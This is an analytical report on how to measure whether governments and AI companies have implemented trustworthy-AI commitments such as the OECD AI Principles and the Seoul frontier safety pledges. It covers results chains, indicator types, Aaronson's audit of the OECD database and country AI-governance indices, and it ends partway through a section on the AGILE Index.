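# Measuring whether trustworthy AI commitments are implemented: from spending and programmes to outcomes

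## What has been promised, and how keeping a promise can be measured

"Trustworthy AI" usually means AI that is safe, fair, transparent and accountable. Since 2019, governments and AI companies have repeatedly promised in public to develop, use and govern AI in that way. These promises are commitments whether or not they are legally binding, and most of the well-known ones are voluntary. Implementing a commitment means carrying it out.

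Implementing a commitment does not guarantee the result people wanted. A company may promise to test its systems, test every one of them, and still release systems that hurt people because it tested for the wrong faults. Anyone checking a commitment therefore has to find out both what the signatories did and what changed afterwards. Governments mostly monitor their promises by counting strategies, budgets and programmes, and these counts show much more about what officials did than about what changed.

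### The main commitments

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of 38 member countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in 2019, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. Its ten provisions are known as the OECD AI Principles. Five are values: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law and human rights, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The other five recommend that governments invest in AI research, foster the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, shape a suitable policy environment, prepare workers, and co-operate internationally. Ministers revised the text in May 2024, partly to take account of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

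By December 2023, all 38 OECD members and eight other countries had adhered to the Principles (OECD, 2024). Adherence creates no legal duty. The OECD describes its recommendations as political commitments that adherents are expected to "do their best" to implement.

Under Principle 1.4, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". They should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions, and people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

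Governments also made a promise about measurement. Under Principle 2.5(d), they should encourage the development and use of "internationally comparable indicators to measure AI research, development and deployment" ("indicators" was "metrics" in the 2019 wording). They should also "gather the evidence base to assess progress in the implementation of these principles". Read narrowly, this commits them to measuring how much AI there is and how far their policies have progressed, and it doesn't mention failures or harm. But one could argue that "these principles" include 1.4, and that assessing progress on 1.4 requires finding out whether AI systems are in fact safe.

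Companies made their own promises from 2023. In July of that year seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments, according to a law firm's briefing, WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised:

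- red-teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its faults;
- information sharing with governments and with one another;
- investment in security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses;
- ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- public reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- research on societal risks;
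- work on AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments that concern particular models cover only generative models more powerful than any that companies had released by then. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force. Fortune (2023) pointed out that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

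In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, followed with a voluntary code. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists eleven actions. Much of it repeats the White House list. The additions include work on technical standards and safeguards for personal data and intellectual property. The G7 governments also committed to drawing up proposals for monitoring tools that would help organisations "stay accountable for the implementation of these actions".

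The strongest single pledge dates from May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. ("Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models.) Four more, Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, as the news service MLex (2025) reported. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below them. The companies choose the thresholds themselves, with input from governments and others.

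The latest commitment is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, whose full text is in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publication of their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and faster sharing of information about serious incidents. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control and support for outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government lists nine governments, including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies.

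### The results chain

Evaluators of public programmes, especially in foreign aid, use a standard model called the results chain to lay out the steps between a promise and its effect. Some of its vocabulary comes from the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development*, which the OECD wrote for development aid but considers usable in any field of public policy.

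The chain has five links, and an indicator measures something at one of them. Inputs are resources such as money, staff and computing power. Activities are what people do with those resources. Outputs are what the activities directly produce, which ALNAP's *Glossary* for humanitarian agencies describes as "products, goods and services". Outcomes are the changes in behaviour or conditions that follow, and ALNAP counts unwanted changes as well as intended ones. Impact is the final effect on people and society. Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, calls this the "ultimate outcome" in its *Results-Based Management Tip Sheet 2.1*, meaning a change in the state, conditions or well-being of the people a programme is meant to benefit.

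The line between outputs and outcomes causes the most confusion. A useful rule of thumb is that an outcome depends on someone else acting. A testing institute can publish a report on its own, so the report is an output. A safer AI system is an outcome, because the developer has to read the report and fix the system.

Suppose a government applies the promise of "robust, secure and safe" AI to AI assistants that answer patients' questions about their medicines, and founds an institute to test them. The table shows each stage of the chain for this promise. All its figures are invented.

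| Link | Invented indicator |
|---|---|
| Input | €40 million a year and 60 staff for the testing institute |
| Activity | 25 assistants tested in a year |
| Output | 25 public test reports, with 110 faults listed |
| Outcome | Dangerous answers per 100,000 patient conversations: 12 before the institute opened, 7 two years later |
| Impact | Hospital admissions for medicine errors per million patients who use an assistant: 30 before, 26 two years later |

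Global Affairs Canada describes each level of the chain as stemming from the one below. This is a hypothesis about causes, and it can fail at any step. The institute could spend its money on a building and test little. It could test with questions that no patient would ask. Developers could ignore the reports. Dangerous answers could become rarer while admissions stay the same, because the patients who were harmed had never relied on the assistant.

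Most of the company commitments are in the upper half of the table. In the White House list, investment in security is an input, red-teaming is an activity and a public report on a model is an output. No company promised that its models would fail less often than some stated rate. The Seoul commitments are grouped under three headings called "Outcomes", and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) presented them to the press as "safety outcomes". In the results chain they are mostly activities, in which companies assess and manage risks, assign responsibilities and are open about what they do. To show they had done this, the companies offered to publish a safety framework, which is an output.

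The pledge to hold back a model that is too risky comes closer to an outcome, since honouring it would prevent certain dangers. But outsiders can check whether a company has kept it only if the risk thresholds are precise. The signatories of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve developers published and found their commitments so vague that it was hard to determine whether the companies had kept them.

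OECD Principle 1.4, by contrast, is a promise about an outcome, because it describes the systems themselves. Its weakness is that the adherents never said how much risk is "unreasonable".

### Structural, process and outcome indicators

Human rights monitors faced the same problem earlier, because states may ratify treaties, pass laws and set up institutions but go on mistreating people. The UN human rights office developed a method for tracking both these steps and how people are treated. The UN's treaty bodies, the expert committees that monitor the treaties, endorsed the method in June 2008 (United Nations, 2011). The office's guide is *Human Rights Indicators*.

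The office uses three types of indicator. Structural indicators show whether a state has accepted an obligation and intends to meet it, for instance by ratifying a treaty or passing a law. Process indicators measure the state's efforts. Outcome indicators measure the results of those efforts by how far people enjoy the right. For the medicine assistants, a structural indicator would be a law that forbids the sale of untested assistants. A process indicator would be the share of assistants on sale that the institute has tested, say 25 out of 40. An outcome indicator would be the rate of dangerous answers. Process indicators roughly cover the inputs, activities and outputs of the results chain, while structural indicators record a step that comes before any money is spent.

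The office describes people's enjoyment of their rights as the primary thing to measure, but it argues against measuring such outcomes alone. A state that ratifies a treaty takes on an "obligation of conduct", a duty to act in certain ways, and monitors who measure only results overlook that duty. Outcomes are also poor for diagnosis, since the number of arbitrary detentions in a country shows how large the violation is but not why it happens.

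Both arguments apply to AI. Most of the promises companies made in 2023 and 2024 were about what they would do, so process indicators are the right way to measure whether they kept them. If a company promised to red-team its models, evidence that it did so shows that it kept its promise, but doesn't show that the models are safe.

The UN guide also distinguishes an indicator from a benchmark, which is a value that someone commits to reach by a given time. For example, the share of one-year-olds who are vaccinated is an indicator, and a commitment to raise it to 90 per cent, or by ten percentage points, within a set period is a benchmark. The United Nations holds that benchmarks strengthen accountability because they commit a state to a definite standard of performance. Observers could design indicators for nearly everything in the Paris Call, such as the number of evaluations that signatories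 publish in the standard format. But the Call sets no deadline or target value, so nobody could use those indicators to show that a signatory had broken a promise.

### Four ways to misread an indicator

An indicator is valid to the degree that it measures what its users say it measures. The United Nations gives the example that the proportion of people who can regularly see a doctor is more relevant to the right to health than the total number of doctors in the country. Similarly, in courts, the competence of judges may matter more than their number. The number of AI safety tests has the same defect when used as an indicator of safety. But an outcome indicator can lack validity too. The rate of dangerous answers in the table is relevant to whether the assistants are "safe", and partly to whether they are "robust", meaning that they still work when a patient misspells a drug's name or describes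 symptoms oddly. It is not relevant to whether they are "secure", because it would stay the same even if thieves stole every patient's records from an assistant.

Exposure is the amount of use over which people count failures. Suppose that patients held one million conversations with the assistants in the year before the institute opened, and three million in the second year after. At 12 dangerous answers per 100,000 conversations, the earlier total is 120. At 7 per 100,000, the later total is 210. A newspaper with only the totals would report that dangerous answers had risen by 75 per cent. A patient who asks a question is nevertheless safer than before, because

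$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{failures}}{\text{exposure}}$$

and exposure grew faster than failures did. Neither number is wrong. The total matters to hospitals, which have to treat everyone who comes to harm, and the rate matters to anyone who wants to know whether the assistants improved.

Attribution means showing that a change happened because of the commitment and would not have happened anyway. The rate fell by five, from 12 to 7, but AI developers improve their models all the time for commercial reasons. Imagine a neighbouring country with the same assistants and no testing institute, where the rate fell from 12 to 8. The best estimate of what the institute achieved is then the difference between the two changes:

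$$(7-12)-(8-12) = -1$$

So the institute prevented one of the five dangerous answers eliminated per 100,000 conversations, and the other four would have been eliminated without it. This estimate holds only if the rate of dangerous answers would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the institute. It could also be too low, because a developer that fixes a fault after a test in one country will probably release the fixed version in the other.

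Sociologists who study organisations use the term "decoupling" for two kinds of gap. The first is between formal policy and practice, for example when the law forbids the sale of untested assistants but companies go on selling 15 of them. The second is between practice and result, for example when the institute tests all 40 assistants, as the law requires, but dangerous answers stay as common as before. An auditor can discover the first kind by checking whether the tests took place. Only an outcome indicator can reveal the second, because the auditor would find all the paperwork in order.

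The White House commitments allowed this second kind of gap. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, published by the research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that the companies agreed to red-team their models but did not explicitly commit to any way the findings would affect release decisions. A company could run every test it promised, learn that a model was dangerous, and release it anyway without breaking its red-teaming commitment.

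### Goodhart's law

Indicators also change the behaviour of the people they measure. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the government, pleased with the institute's 25 tests a year, orders it to carry out 50 with the same staff. The staff halve the time they spend on each test and pick the simplest assistants, which are quicker to test. The institute reaches its target, but the number of faults it finds drops from 110 to 70, so more tests no longer mean more scrutiny.

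Outcome indicators are subject to the same pressure. A developer that has to report dangerous answers can lower the number by making its assistant safer or, more easily, by narrowing its definition of "dangerous". An indicator is therefore more reliable when someone other than the organisation being judged collects the data and decides what counts.

### Why governments count inputs and activities first

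Given all this, it may look perverse that official monitoring starts with budgets and programmes. Governments have reasons for it, and some are good.

Inputs and activities are visible earlier than outcomes. A ministry knows its budget as soon as parliament approves it, while the fall in dangerous answers took two years to appear, even in a hypothetical case that turned out well. Outcomes could take even longer to measure for the severe risks that the Seoul signatories had in mind, because those outcomes are disasters that everyone hopes will never happen.

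Figures on spending and programmes are also easy to collect. The OECD follows its adherents' policies mainly through a survey in which national officials report new initiatives twice a year, with details such as the budget and the target group. The officials can fill it in without examining an AI system. To measure how often AI systems give patients dangerous answers, researchers would have to get records of conversations from private companies, protect the patients' privacy, agree on what "dangerous" means, and pay doctors or pharmacists to read a large sample. The United Nations acknowledges that in its own field, too, figures on what is available, such as the number of doctors, are often easier to compile than figures on who has access to it.

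Finally, governments control their inputs and activities. A minister can decide to fund a testing institute but cannot decide how a company abroad trains its next model. Officials are partly justified in resisting a grade that depends on other people's choices.

The argument that it is too early to tell is weaker in late 2026, seven years after governments adopted the Principles, than it was in 2024. In its report that year, the OECD called arrangements to monitor and evaluate national AI strategies "still rare" and expected them to spread as the strategies matured. The argument from control holds up longer, but it is about who is to blame. People who want to know whether the AI systems around them are safe need an answer regardless of who is at fault.

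Early counts are useful for ruling out an effect. If the testing institute has no staff, it cannot have tested anything, so any fall in dangerous answers must have another cause. An observer can check staffing in the first year, long before there are outcomes to measure. Staff and money do not prove an effect, however, since an institute with 60 staff and €40 million may still make no difference to any patient.

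## Governments' reports on their own AI policies

Most of what outsiders know about how governments carry out their AI commitments comes from the governments themselves. The OECD maintains the largest collection of this information in a public database. In 2024 it relied mainly on this database when it told ministers that governments were implementing the AI Principles.

### How the OECD follows its Principles

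In 2019 the OECD's Council instructed its digital policy committee to monitor the Principles and report back within five years. OECD staff began collecting evidence in 2020 through the twice-yearly survey of national officials. They invite one national contact point in each participating jurisdiction to complete it. The answers go into the database, which anyone can search by country, type of instrument or target group.

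The trade and data governance scholar Susan Ariel Aaronson (2022) pointed out in *A Missed Opportunity to Further Build Trust in AI* that national officials don't list every initiative they have, so the ones they choose to list reveal their priorities.

By January 2024, the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The 46 adherents and the European Union had reported 850 of them. Forty-one adherents had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. The OECD presented these figures to ministers in its 2024 Report to Council and concluded that the "wealth of policy initiatives" demonstrated the adherents' commitment.

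The figures overlap and are incomplete. The OECD linked about 290 of the adherents' initiatives to the Principle on research, 400 to the one on data and computing infrastructure, and over 200 to the one on skills and jobs. These add up to about 890, more than the total of 850, so some initiatives must count towards several Principles. A single national strategy can serve as evidence for nearly all ten. The OECD gave no count for the safety principle, 1.4.

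Some of the strategies are also older than the Principles, which date from May 2019. Finland published its first strategy in 2017, and France, Germany and Sweden published theirs in 2018, according to a country table in a later study by the OECD (2025). These first strategies can't have been carrying out commitments that didn't yet exist, though the governments may well have acted in line with the Principles anyway, and France and Germany have since updated their strategies. The figure of 41 is a count of existing strategies and doesn't show how many exist because of the Principles.

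Government spending on AI is also hard to measure, although inputs are supposed to be the easy part. The survey has a field for budgets, but the OECD described information on publicly funded AI research as "imprecise and difficult to compare". The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, found a similar gap when it examined the EU's own plans for AI. According to EU Reporter's *Digital technology*, the auditors concluded that nobody was monitoring investment systematically.

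### How a list becomes a verdict

The 2024 Report to Council goes through the ten Principles one at a time. For each, the OECD lists examples of what adherents have done, usually suggests changes to the Principle's wording, and always ends with a sentence that begins "Evidence indicates progress by Adherents".

Principle 1.4 shows how much evidence it takes to earn it. The OECD's examples are these:

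- Canada requires federal institutions to complete and publish an impact assessment before they launch an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions. Mexico has a guide for assessing systems that its federal administration develops.
- Türkiye is working on a national data dictionary, an inventory meant to help keep track of data. A US presidential memorandum aims to improve access to traceable federal data.
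- Austria, Denmark, Germany, Japan, Lithuania and the United Kingdom have passed or amended laws that define the use of self-driving cars on their roads.

The next three paragraphs are about how to improve the text of the Principle, and they are followed by the conclusion that the evidence indicates progress on "robustness, security, and safety".

The Canadian rule is the best example because it binds the institutions and should produce a public document for each system. A reader would still want to know how many institutions complied, and whether an assessment ever led one to change or abandon a system. Türkiye's dictionary was still in preparation. The laws on self-driving cars could increase or reduce accidents, since a law that sets conditions for using such cars may also allow them onto the road. The OECD cited no accident rates, failure rates or counts of unsafe systems withdrawn. The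 examples come from ten countries, and there are 46 adherents.

The OECD's verdict can be read more charitably. The OECD said in its summary that adherents had "advanced" initiatives to follow the recommendations to governments and to turn the values into action. If "implementing" means only that governments are making policy, the examples support the verdict, and the human rights monitors who insist on checking a state's conduct as well as its results would see some value in that. But governments could hardly fail to earn a verdict of this kind. On jobs and skills, the OECD wrote that efforts to monitor AI's effect on the labour market "appear limited to date" and that more needed to be done, yet it opened its conclusion with the same phrase. The charitable reading also fits Principle 1.4 poorly, because that principle describes how AI systems should behave. A reader who sees "progress"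 on safety will naturally think that the systems are getting safer, and the examples provide no evidence either way.

The OECD supplemented the database with a questionnaire to national delegates in December 2023. Seventeen respondents answered the question on the main opportunities of generative AI, and seven answered the one on its main risks. The text reports that "most Adherents" saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks, although seven respondents cannot represent most of the 46 adherents.

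Some of the written answers are more informative than the charts. Several governments said they had trouble turning the values into practical measures because the Principles are so broad, and some lacked the technical knowledge or the money. Some asked the OECD to set up mechanisms for monitoring and reporting on implementation. One thought that more work might be needed to assess whether the Principles are effective, particularly against the risks of frontier systems. These requests are consistent with the OECD's remark that arrangements for monitoring and evaluation were still rare, but they are harder to reconcile with ten verdicts of progress.

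### What Aaronson found when she checked the database

The most thorough outside check of the database is Susan Ariel Aaronson's *Building Trust in AI* (2023). Aaronson and a research assistant reviewed everything that 61 countries and the European Union had posted by August 2022, sorted the entries by type, and compared them with what the governments published at home. She wanted to know whether governments evaluated their AI programmes, and how well.

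The database listed 814 initiatives. About 30 entries were blank and four were duplicates, which left 780. Governments had marked 48 of these as evaluated, and Aaronson followed up on each one.

| What Aaronson found | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| A completed evaluation with a clear method | 4 |
| A document labelled as an evaluation but with no method, which she classed as in progress | 3 |
| No link to any evaluation | 27 |
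| A report that was not an evaluation | 8 |
| A link to an error page | 3 |
| A link to a government website without the evaluation | 2 |
| A document she could not translate | 1 |

Aaronson could confirm evaluations for four of the 814 initiatives (0.49 per cent). The governments' own labels indicated twelve times as many.

She distinguished reports, which describe a situation or programme, from evaluations, which examine whether a programme met its objectives. In the chapter *What Is the Relationship between Trust and AI?*, she adopted the World Bank's requirements that an evaluation be useful for decisions, credible in its methods and independent of political and organisational pressure. She judged all four evaluations to be useful and credible, but none completely independent.

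Three of the four evaluations predate the OECD's adoption of its Principles, and none of those three assessed an AI policy. One, from 2011, examined whether Norway's data protection authority had the staff and expertise to do its job. Another, from 2015, was about Genome Canada, which funds genomics research. In the third, from March 2019, an international panel reviewed Denmark's general innovation fund, relying partly on the fund's self-assessment.

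The remaining case is the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which aimed to strengthen AI research and to attract and keep talented researchers. The Canadian government gave the research institute CIFAR 125 million dollars in 2017 to support it. CIFAR and the consultancy Accenture assessed the results in 2020 and found a "coordinated and flourishing ecosystem" of AI centres. Aaronson could not tell how independent this assessment was, given CIFAR's close involvement, and she added in her 2022 draft that nobody knew whether the strategy was building trust in Canadian AI. Among the 814 initiatives that governments had reported to an observatory for trustworthy AI, this was the only AI strategy for which she could confirm a completed evaluation, and that evaluation mainly examined the strength of Canada's research.

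The share of AI spending programmes that governments had evaluated by 2022 was probably higher than her figure of 0.49 per cent. The 814 entries include strategies, advisory bodies, public dialogues and statements of principle, and it isn't obvious what it would mean to evaluate some of these. She also looked for evaluations only where officials had said there was one, so she would have missed any that they forgot to mention. Her figure is a good measure of how rarely an entry in the database led to evidence that a programme had worked.

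Aaronson also found entries that did not match the national record. Some were inaccurate or out of date, and some listed public consultations for which she could find no evidence. OECD staff told her that a contact point may not have complete information from all the agencies that work on AI, and that some countries report everything while others report less. The database therefore omits some activities and includes others that may not have happened. A country with 50 entries may have a more diligent contact point than a country with 20, rather than more AI policies.

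Aaronson was also surprised by how few initiatives seemed to be about trust. Only 41, or five per cent, had a word such as "trustworthy", "responsible", "inclusive" or "ethical" in the title. The OECD classed 170 as relating to its values-based Principles. The OECD's number is the better guide because, as Aaronson acknowledged, a search of titles misses measures such as Canada's rules on automated decisions. Even so, 170 is only about a fifth of the database, and governments mostly reported what they had done to build up AI at home.

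### Was it too early to evaluate?

OECD staff who commented on a draft of the study said that most of the national initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them effectively. They added that they encouraged countries to evaluate their own programmes and advised them to think about which data they would need. Aaronson answered that some of the programmes had started decades earlier, such as an Italian initiative from 1969 and a Belgian one from 1984, and that governments had had years to develop a method for evaluating them.

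The OECD had the stronger argument in this 2022 exchange, at least on the narrow point. The Italian entry is a supercomputing centre and the Belgian entry is a microelectronics centre. Both long predate AI policies, and governments evidently listed them because they are useful for AI. Evaluating either centre would provide little evidence of whether a policy on trustworthy AI was working.

But the defence that it is too early to judge results holds only for a time, and evaluators can start before final results are in. They can record the situation at the outset and decide what they will later compare it with. If officials had collected such baselines in 2020, they could use them now. The OECD's advice to think ahead about data was sound, but whether governments followed it is an open question.

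### UNESCO's readiness assessments

The member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. In 2023, UNESCO published a Readiness Assessment Methodology to help them find out how well prepared they are to implement the Recommendation. Assessors work through questions under five headings: law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. The questions cover both rules, such as whether the country has a data protection law or an AI strategy, and statistics, such as how many people use the internet or how much the country spends on research. Each assessment leads to a country report with recommendations, and UNESCO does not rank the countries.

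Fixed questions are better than the OECD's open invitation to list initiatives at recording what a country lacks. A country without a data protection law has to answer no when asked if it has one, whereas in the OECD's database it would have one fewer entry.

UNESCO's readiness assessments show little about results, because most of the answers are structural indicators or inputs. A country could score well under all five headings without ever inspecting an AI system. Participation is also voluntary, so governments with the most to hide can stay away, and those that take part help to carry out the assessment. The assessments would be more useful if UNESCO repeated them every few years, because a second round would show whether countries had closed the gaps found in the first.

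### National evaluations since 2024

In November 2025 the OECD published *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, the best recent evidence on whether governments have begun to evaluate their AI strategies. The Coordinated Plan is a joint commitment by the European Commission and the EU's 27 member states. It mainly aims to promote AI, though trustworthy AI is also among its goals.

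The OECD's *Overview* chapter explains that staff did their own desk research, sent all 27 governments a survey between July and October 2024, and interviewed officials from 23 of them, partly to clear up inconsistencies in the answers. This method was stronger than asking governments to fill in a database, but the evidence still came from official sources, and the OECD checked its notes on each country with that country's authorities.

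More than half of the governments said they had evaluated their national strategy, apparently a great improvement on what Aaronson found. However, relatively few had published the results, and some of the evaluations only checked how far implementation had got. The OECD concluded that the lack of external evaluations and regular public reporting made "assessment of collective progress difficult", and it recommended common indicators at EU level.

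That conclusion is in tension with the verdicts of April 2024. Most EU countries are also adherents to the AI Principles, and both assessments cover largely the same strategies. The OECD found progress on every Principle when it reviewed the database, but its staff found collective progress hard to assess when they asked governments how they knew whether their strategies were working.

Fewer than half of the 27 countries had well-defined performance indicators for their AI strategies. The OECD's details on several countries show what governments choose to track.

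| Country | What the government follows |
|---|---|
| Austria | 65 measures in its 2024 implementation plan, of which it had completed 55 |
| Malta | 72 action points |
| Spain | Timelines and deliverables, plus indicators of each project's impact, which it reviews every quarter |
| France | Start-ups, investment, AI adoption and publications |
| Germany | No overall indicators; each lead ministry monitors its own actions |

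Austria's government reports that 55 of its measures, or 85 per cent, are complete and 10 are unfinished. This is a good example of this kind of reporting because the results are published and citizens can see how much remains to be done. The figure measures only implementation, not whether the completed measures achieved anything.

The French indicators go further along the results chain because they include an outcome, the adoption of AI by companies. Several other countries also use an outcome measure, taken from the EU's Digital Decade programme, which sets a target of 75 per cent of businesses using technologies such as cloud computing, data analytics and AI by 2030. But these are outcomes of a policy to spread AI, and the figures would be just as high if the AI that companies adopted were unsafe.

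European governments have accepted a numerical target for businesses' use of cloud computing, even though ministers cannot make businesses adopt it. This weakens one of the excuses for not measuring safety, which is that officials resist being graded on things they do not control, such as how safely a company builds its models. Governments seem willing to answer for companies' choices when the outcome is economic growth.

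The formal evaluations that the OECD names have a similar bias. France's Court of Auditors examined the research part of the French strategy in 2023. Three German ministries evaluated their strategy in 2023 and 2024, and asked the OECD to compare Germany's AI sector with those of other countries. Ireland published a progress report with its revised strategy in 2024. Malta carried out an impact assessment but did not release it. Spain's quarterly indicators are the most likely to contain evidence of results, but they cover single projects. As the OECD describes these exercises, none tested whether AI systems had become safer, fairer or more transparent since the strategy began. Two years after the OECD's report to ministers, its prediction that monitoring would spread as strategies matured looks half right, because governments do monitor more but mostly track delivery and growth.

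Summaries also tend to play down unfavourable findings. The European Commission funded the study and is jointly responsible for the plan. Its summary, *New OECD-EC Report*, said that a growing number of governments were setting up mechanisms to evaluate or update their strategies, but did not mention that few had published what they found.

### Changes to the monitoring in 2025 and 2026

The OECD has replaced its old database with a Policy Navigator. According to *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, it covers more than 1,300 initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. The increase from 1,020 partly reflects wider coverage, so the 27 per cent rise does not measure growth in policy alone.

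Some of the changes address problems that Aaronson found. Updates appear faster, and each entry shows the date of its last revision. The OECD's analysts now submit entries alongside the national contact points, so the Navigator depends less on what governments choose to report. The Navigator also has an entry for itself. *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025) records that a contact point added the entry in July 2025 and that an OECD analyst updated it that December. This entry shows the new labels in use and how broadly the Navigator defines an initiative.

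The Navigator's stated purposes are to help policymakers identify trends, follow how policies spread and compare their own initiatives with others. They do not include finding out whether the initiatives work. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* reported that the OECD has also issued a policy toolkit with examples and options for governments that want to put the Principles into practice. This guidance addresses the complaint that the Principles were too vague to act on, but it does not measure anything. The OECD.AI Index is a composite index that concentrates on the five recommendations to governments.

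The European Commission (2026) announced in May that the monitoring of national strategies was serving as a baseline for governments as they align and update their plans. This is a step forward because earlier evaluators lacked a baseline, but the monitoring records only policies. The Commission also plans an AI Observatory, which will estimate public and private investment in AI using a method developed with the OECD. These estimates would fill the gap the auditors complained about, but they would be another input indicator.

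Digital government more broadly shows the same pattern. The OECD's latest survey of it, covering 36 members and eight candidate countries, found that governments tend to do better at setting strategy than at implementation and monitoring, according to Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation*.

### What an inventory can establish

An inventory is decent evidence that a policy exists, mainly because anyone can check its entries. Aaronson could find the dead links only because the OECD had published them. An inventory also shows how policies spread. The rise from a few national AI strategies to 41 is too large to be explained by errors in the database.

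Self-reporting shows even more clearly where governments have borrowed from the OECD AI Principles. The OECD told ministers that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use its definition of an "AI system". Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that they had drawn on the Principles for their national strategies. The hardest thing to show about a voluntary commitment is normally that it caused a change, but the shared definition is clear evidence that the Principles have influenced what governments write.

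Influencing what governments write is the first step towards influencing AI systems, but a government can publish a strategy and do nothing more. It may adopt one because its neighbours have, or because an international organisation keeps a list. The inventory does not show whether a government intends to implement its strategy, since either way the entry under "national AI strategy" has a date and a link.

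Missing entries are harder still to interpret. If an adherent lists nothing under safety, its government may have done nothing, or its contact point may not know about the transport ministry's work on self-driving cars.

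## Country indices of AI governance

Comparing countries using a database of policies is difficult because the reader has to go through hundreds of entries and decide how much each one should count. Several organisations do this work and publish the result as a composite index, a single score made by rescaling, weighting and combining many indicators. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares how the makers of these indices choose, group and weight indicators, but does not compare the resulting scores.

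### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD.AI Index, which the OECD (2026) published on 19 February 2026, is the closest thing to an official measure of whether governments have implemented the AI Principles. It combines 28 indicators into five components and covers the OECD's member countries. The OECD hopes to add the other adherents when it has comparable data for them.

The OECD originally planned a broader index. On its early project page, *AI Index*, it promised a framework built on all ten Principles, so that policymakers could assess "not just the innovativeness of AI policies and practices but also their trustworthiness". It also promised measures of trust and of AI's environmental impact. The OECD aimed to have the index ready for the 2024 review of the Principles but published it almost two years after that review. The five components of the published index correspond to the five recommendations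 to governments, so the five values, including Principle 1.4 on robustness, security and safety, have no components of their own.

A lack of data is one likely reason. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability over time do not exist. Without such data, the OECD could hardly have compared its members in these areas. NRAT's *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary by Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, describes the index as modular, so the OECD could add these data later.

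The choice of the five recommendations largely determines which links of the results chain the index can measure. The indicators in this table are examples of what someone would count for each recommendation, not the OECD's own 28 indicators.

| Component | Natural indicators | Link in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Investing in AI research and development | Public research money; scientific papers | Input; output |
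| Fostering an inclusive ecosystem for AI | Computing power; open datasets | Input; output |
| Shaping the governance and policy environment | AI laws; oversight bodies | Structural |
| Building human capacity and preparing for changes in jobs | Training courses; workers with AI skills | Activity; outcome |
| International co-operation | Agreements joined; joint projects | Structural; activity |

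The share of workers with AI skills is an outcome, but it is an outcome of skills policy. A country could rank first on all five components even if the AI systems in its hospitals gave dangerous advice.

On its page about the index, the OECD warns that the index is not intended to rank countries, does not provide "an absolute measure of implementation" and does not prescribe policies. These warnings are somewhat inconsistent with the technical paper, in which the OECD (2026) describes the index as a framework "designed to assess countries' implementation" of its Recommendation.

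The two descriptions are compatible if the index measures only relative implementation. It can show a government that its country is behind other members on skills, but not that it has done 70 per cent of what it promised, because the Principles don't define full implementation. The request not to treat the index as a ranking will be harder to enforce, because anyone with comparable scores for several countries can sort them, and newspapers will do so.

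The OECD also advises care in interpreting changes in the index from one year to the next, because the indicators and data may change between annual editions. This warning matters more for anyone tracking commitments, because a five-point rise in a government's score may mean that the government did more or that the OECD found a better source.

### From raw data to a single score

The OECD's technical paper sets out procedures for filling in missing values, putting indicators on a common scale, weighting them and combining them. Every index requires these steps in some form, and there is no neutral way to do any of them. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a paper on Stanford's index of national AI activity, notes that weighting and aggregation attract substantial criticism in research on composite indicators.

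The AGILE Index is useful for seeing the effects of these choices because its makers explain them in detail. The latest edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), scores 40 countries on 43 indicators. It groups the indicators into 17 dimensions and the dimensions into four pillars: AI development, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness.

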